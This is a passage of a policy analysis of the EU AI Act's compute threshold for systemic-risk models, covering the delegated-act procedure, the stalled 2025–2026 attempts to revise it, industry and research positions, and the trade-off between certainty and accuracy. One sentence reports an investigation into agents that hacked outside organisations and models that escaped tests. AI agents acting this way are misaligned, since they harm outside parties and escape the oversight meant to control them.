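Article 51(3) requires the Commission to update the threshold by delegated act, but only "when necessary", which gives it wide discretion. A company or government would find it hard to prove in court that the Commission had waited too long.

The procedure is in Article 97, which the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) restates:

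1. The Commission consults experts from the member states, adopts the act and notifies the Parliament and the Council.
2. Either of them can block it within three months, and either can extend that period by another three.
3. If neither objects, the act enters into force. It can do so sooner if both say in advance that they won't object.

The Commission received this power for five years from 1 August 2024. The power renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects, and either can revoke it at any time.

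An act notified on 1 January 2027 would normally take effect in April, or in July after an extension. If training compute for the leading models keeps growing fivefold a year, it will more than double in the six months to July. A threshold that was right when the Commission chose it would be too low by the time it applied, so the Commission would do better to base it on the compute that models are likely to use by then.

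This timetable also fits poorly with the half-yearly reviews that Erben and colleagues and Hobbhahn and colleagues propose. If each review led to a new act and one of the legislators took the full six months, the next review would begin just as the last change came into force. A delegated act containing a formula, such as a fixed fraction of the largest known training run, would avoid this problem if a formula counts as an amended "threshold".

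The Commission can change the number, but how much further it can go is less certain. Delegated acts can deal only with the non-essential elements of an EU law. Raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 clearly falls within that limit, since the current figure is an initial one under recital 111. Abolishing the compute presumption probably doesn't, because the Commission's power is to "amend" thresholds and "supplement" benchmarks. Replacing the capability criterion with another, such as the number of users, would need a new law.

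The Commission is allowed to add a benchmark, but the legal effect is harder to predict. Article 51(2) bases its presumption on compute, so a benchmark score added under Article 51(3) would help to show that a model has high-impact capabilities but might not shift the burden of proof to the provider the way passing 10^25 FLOP does. The Commission could reduce this uncertainty by writing the score into the act as a threshold. Article 51(3) offers some support for this because it refers to thresholds "listed in paragraphs 1 and 2", although paragraph 1 contains no number.

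### Attempts to update the threshold

The Commission began preparing for a change in September 2024, when its Joint Research Centre, working closely with the AI Office, started assembling a pool of outside experts. The experts' work lasted until June 2025 and informed the guidelines of July 2025.

At the end of that month, the journalist Luca Bertuzzi reported for MLex, a regulatory news service, that the Commission would use the AI Board's meeting on 18 September to brief governments on its plans to update the threshold (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). He wrote that France and Germany wanted a higher number to ease the burden on local firms. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, who led the *International AI Safety Report*, also supported a revision, together with a mechanism for rebuttal. Article 52 already allows a rebuttal, so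 the experts were probably asking for an easier or clearer one.

Some governments and safety researchers could both support a higher threshold, but for different reasons. Governments with a national AI company to protect would like it because fewer models would carry the duties. Safety researchers could favour it because it can help a small regulator focus on the models that matter most. The two groups would probably disagree about how to treat a capable model below the new threshold.

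Bertuzzi also reported that the Commission preferred to keep the update separate from its wider plans to simplify EU digital law. A separate update should have been faster, because the Commission can adopt a delegated act by itself, while a simplification law has to go through both the Parliament and the Council. But the simplification law arrived first.

In February 2026, the Commission listed the criteria for designating models among the tasks it had "de-prioritized" for the year, according to an internal document described in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026). It gave priority to procedural rules for general-purpose models, regulatory sandboxes (supervised schemes for testing new products) and the AI Office's role in market surveillance. Putting procedure first was reasonable, since enforcement was due in August and a fine imposed without proper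 procedure would be easy to overturn. But the decision left the criteria in Annex XIII as vague as before.

By April the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote that experts and governments had urged an update and that tens of models were likely to pass the existing threshold in the coming months. He noted that the threshold reflected the technology of 2023.

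Much of this record depends on one journalist's reporting, and the February story relies on a document that the Commission had not published. However, the threshold in the law did not change, which supports the reporting.

The rules became enforceable on 2 August 2026, making Brussels "the world's top AI regulator", according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). Stan reports that the Commission can now evaluate models before their release and restrict access to them. By mid-October it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). That case depends on whether the Act covers models that escape from a test, which changing the threshold would not settle.

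### The position in December 2026

The threshold is still 10^25 FLOP. The AI Act Service Desk's page on Article 51 showed that figure on 23 November 2026, although the legal text on the page dates from 27 July.

The Digital Omnibus of July 2026 made 43 numbered changes to the AI Act, none of them to Articles 51 to 55 or Annex XIII. The European Parliament and Council did rewrite parts of Article 97, which covers delegated acts, but they kept the Commission's powers over the threshold and the annex. They also added a requirement to give the AI Office adequate resources, subject to the normal budget procedure.

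It is unclear whether the Commission has designated any model. Article 52(6) requires it to publish and update a list of all models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. The Commission's page on that article links to the guidelines but not to a list.

A public list would be useful even if the Commission had designated no models, because it would also cover models that entered the tier through the compute threshold. A company that builds products on a model could check whether its supplier has to assess systemic risks and report incidents. Researchers could compare the list with benchmark results to see which capable models were missing. Publishing the list would also be the simplest way to test whether the threshold works, and the Commission needs no new legal power to do it.

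### What companies and researchers want

*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an unsigned submission in the German parliament's lobby register, is the clearest statement of an industry position. It dates from before August 2025 and asks the Commission to raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP by delegated act, ideally before the duties began to apply that month. It calls direct capability tests the best measure but accepts compute for now, because benchmarks quickly become outdated and lack common standards.

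The submission proposes a capability test as an "optional" alternative to compute. Providers would choose the test if their models were above the compute threshold but scored badly, because they could then leave the tier. They would have no reason to test a capable model that was below the threshold. An optional test would therefore correct the errors that burden companies, but not the errors that keep capable models out of the tier.

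The submission's proposal for modified models has a similar weakness. Under the draft Code of Practice, a modified version of an already assessed model could have skipped a new safety process only if it scored no higher than the original on every leading benchmark of general capability. The submission would require this only in a majority of relevant categories, and it suggests six, including autonomy and advanced software engineering. A modified model could then become much better in those two, which matter most for cyberattacks, and still count as no more capable because its scores in the other four hadn't risen.

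The submission is more persuasive on legal certainty. It objects to a draft rule that added the compute used for a modification to that of the original model. If a small firm used 2 × 10^23 FLOP to adapt a model trained with 9.9 × 10^24, the total would pass 10^25 and the firm would become responsible for a model with systemic risk. The firm might not know this, because the original developer would have to disclose its compute only to the authorities. The rule could also discourage small changes that make a model safer.

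In *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) object on principle to using compute as a threshold. They wrote the paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank whose members include companies and regulators. Amazon and Microsoft were among the project's supporters, though the views are the researchers' own. Technological neutrality means a law shouldn't favour one technical method over another without good reason. The AI Act's original rules for AI systems largely followed this principle, because they depended on what a product was for. Legislators departed from it when they added general-purpose models and set compute thresholds for them.

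Meyers and colleagues expect compute to become a poor indicator of risk as developers make more use of distillation, fine-tuning and small specialised models. A developer that reaches the same capability with less compute gets lighter duties, though there is no safety reason to reward that choice. They recommend that the AI Office reconsider the role of compute thresholds for general-purpose models and for systemic risk.

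The principle of neutrality does more to support the case against compute than to help choose a replacement. A set of written exams favours models that work in language, and an agent test favours those with good supporting software. The Commission's language criterion for general-purpose models isn't neutral either, as ESM3 shows. A capability measure would be more neutral about how a developer trains a model, but it would still have to favour some abilities over others.

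Unlike most of industry, Qureshi and colleagues want the rules to reach more models. Several of them work at the non-profit AI Standards Lab. They think the rules miss some models whose danger lies in a specialised field, and raising the compute threshold would not fix that. Erben and colleagues, like the companies, recommended a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but they want it as part of a system that keeps track of the leading models.

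### Legal certainty and accuracy

A fixed compute threshold helps companies because they can plan around it, and because competitors that use the same amount of compute get the same treatment. A measure based on test results would be more accurate but harder to predict.

Compute gives this certainty only above the threshold. Below it, a model with high-impact capabilities still belongs in the upper tier under Article 51(1)(a), but its provider has no figure to go by. This currently affects a fairly small number of efficient models. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and changed nothing else, the uncertainty would extend to many more, including some of the Claude models with which Anthropic advanced the frontier in 2026. Raising the threshold alone would therefore make the law less certain for some of the developers it is most important to cover.

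The two kinds of error also have unequal consequences. A provider whose model the threshold wrongly includes has to prepare a rebuttal or carry duties it shouldn't have, but it knows about the error and has every reason to complain. A model that is wrongly left out is much harder to notice. Meyers and colleagues point out that providers of models without systemic risk have no comparable duty to monitor them after release or report serious incidents, so the Commission might never receive the evidence that it had missed something.

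This is a reason to change the threshold and the designation criteria together. Article 51(3) allows the Commission to raise the threshold and add benchmarks in a single act, and Article 52(4) allows it to put figures into Annex XIII. If it fixed those figures for a year at a time, providers below the new threshold would know before releasing a model which scores were likely to lead to designation. They would have less certainty than a single number provides, but more than Annex XIII provides today.
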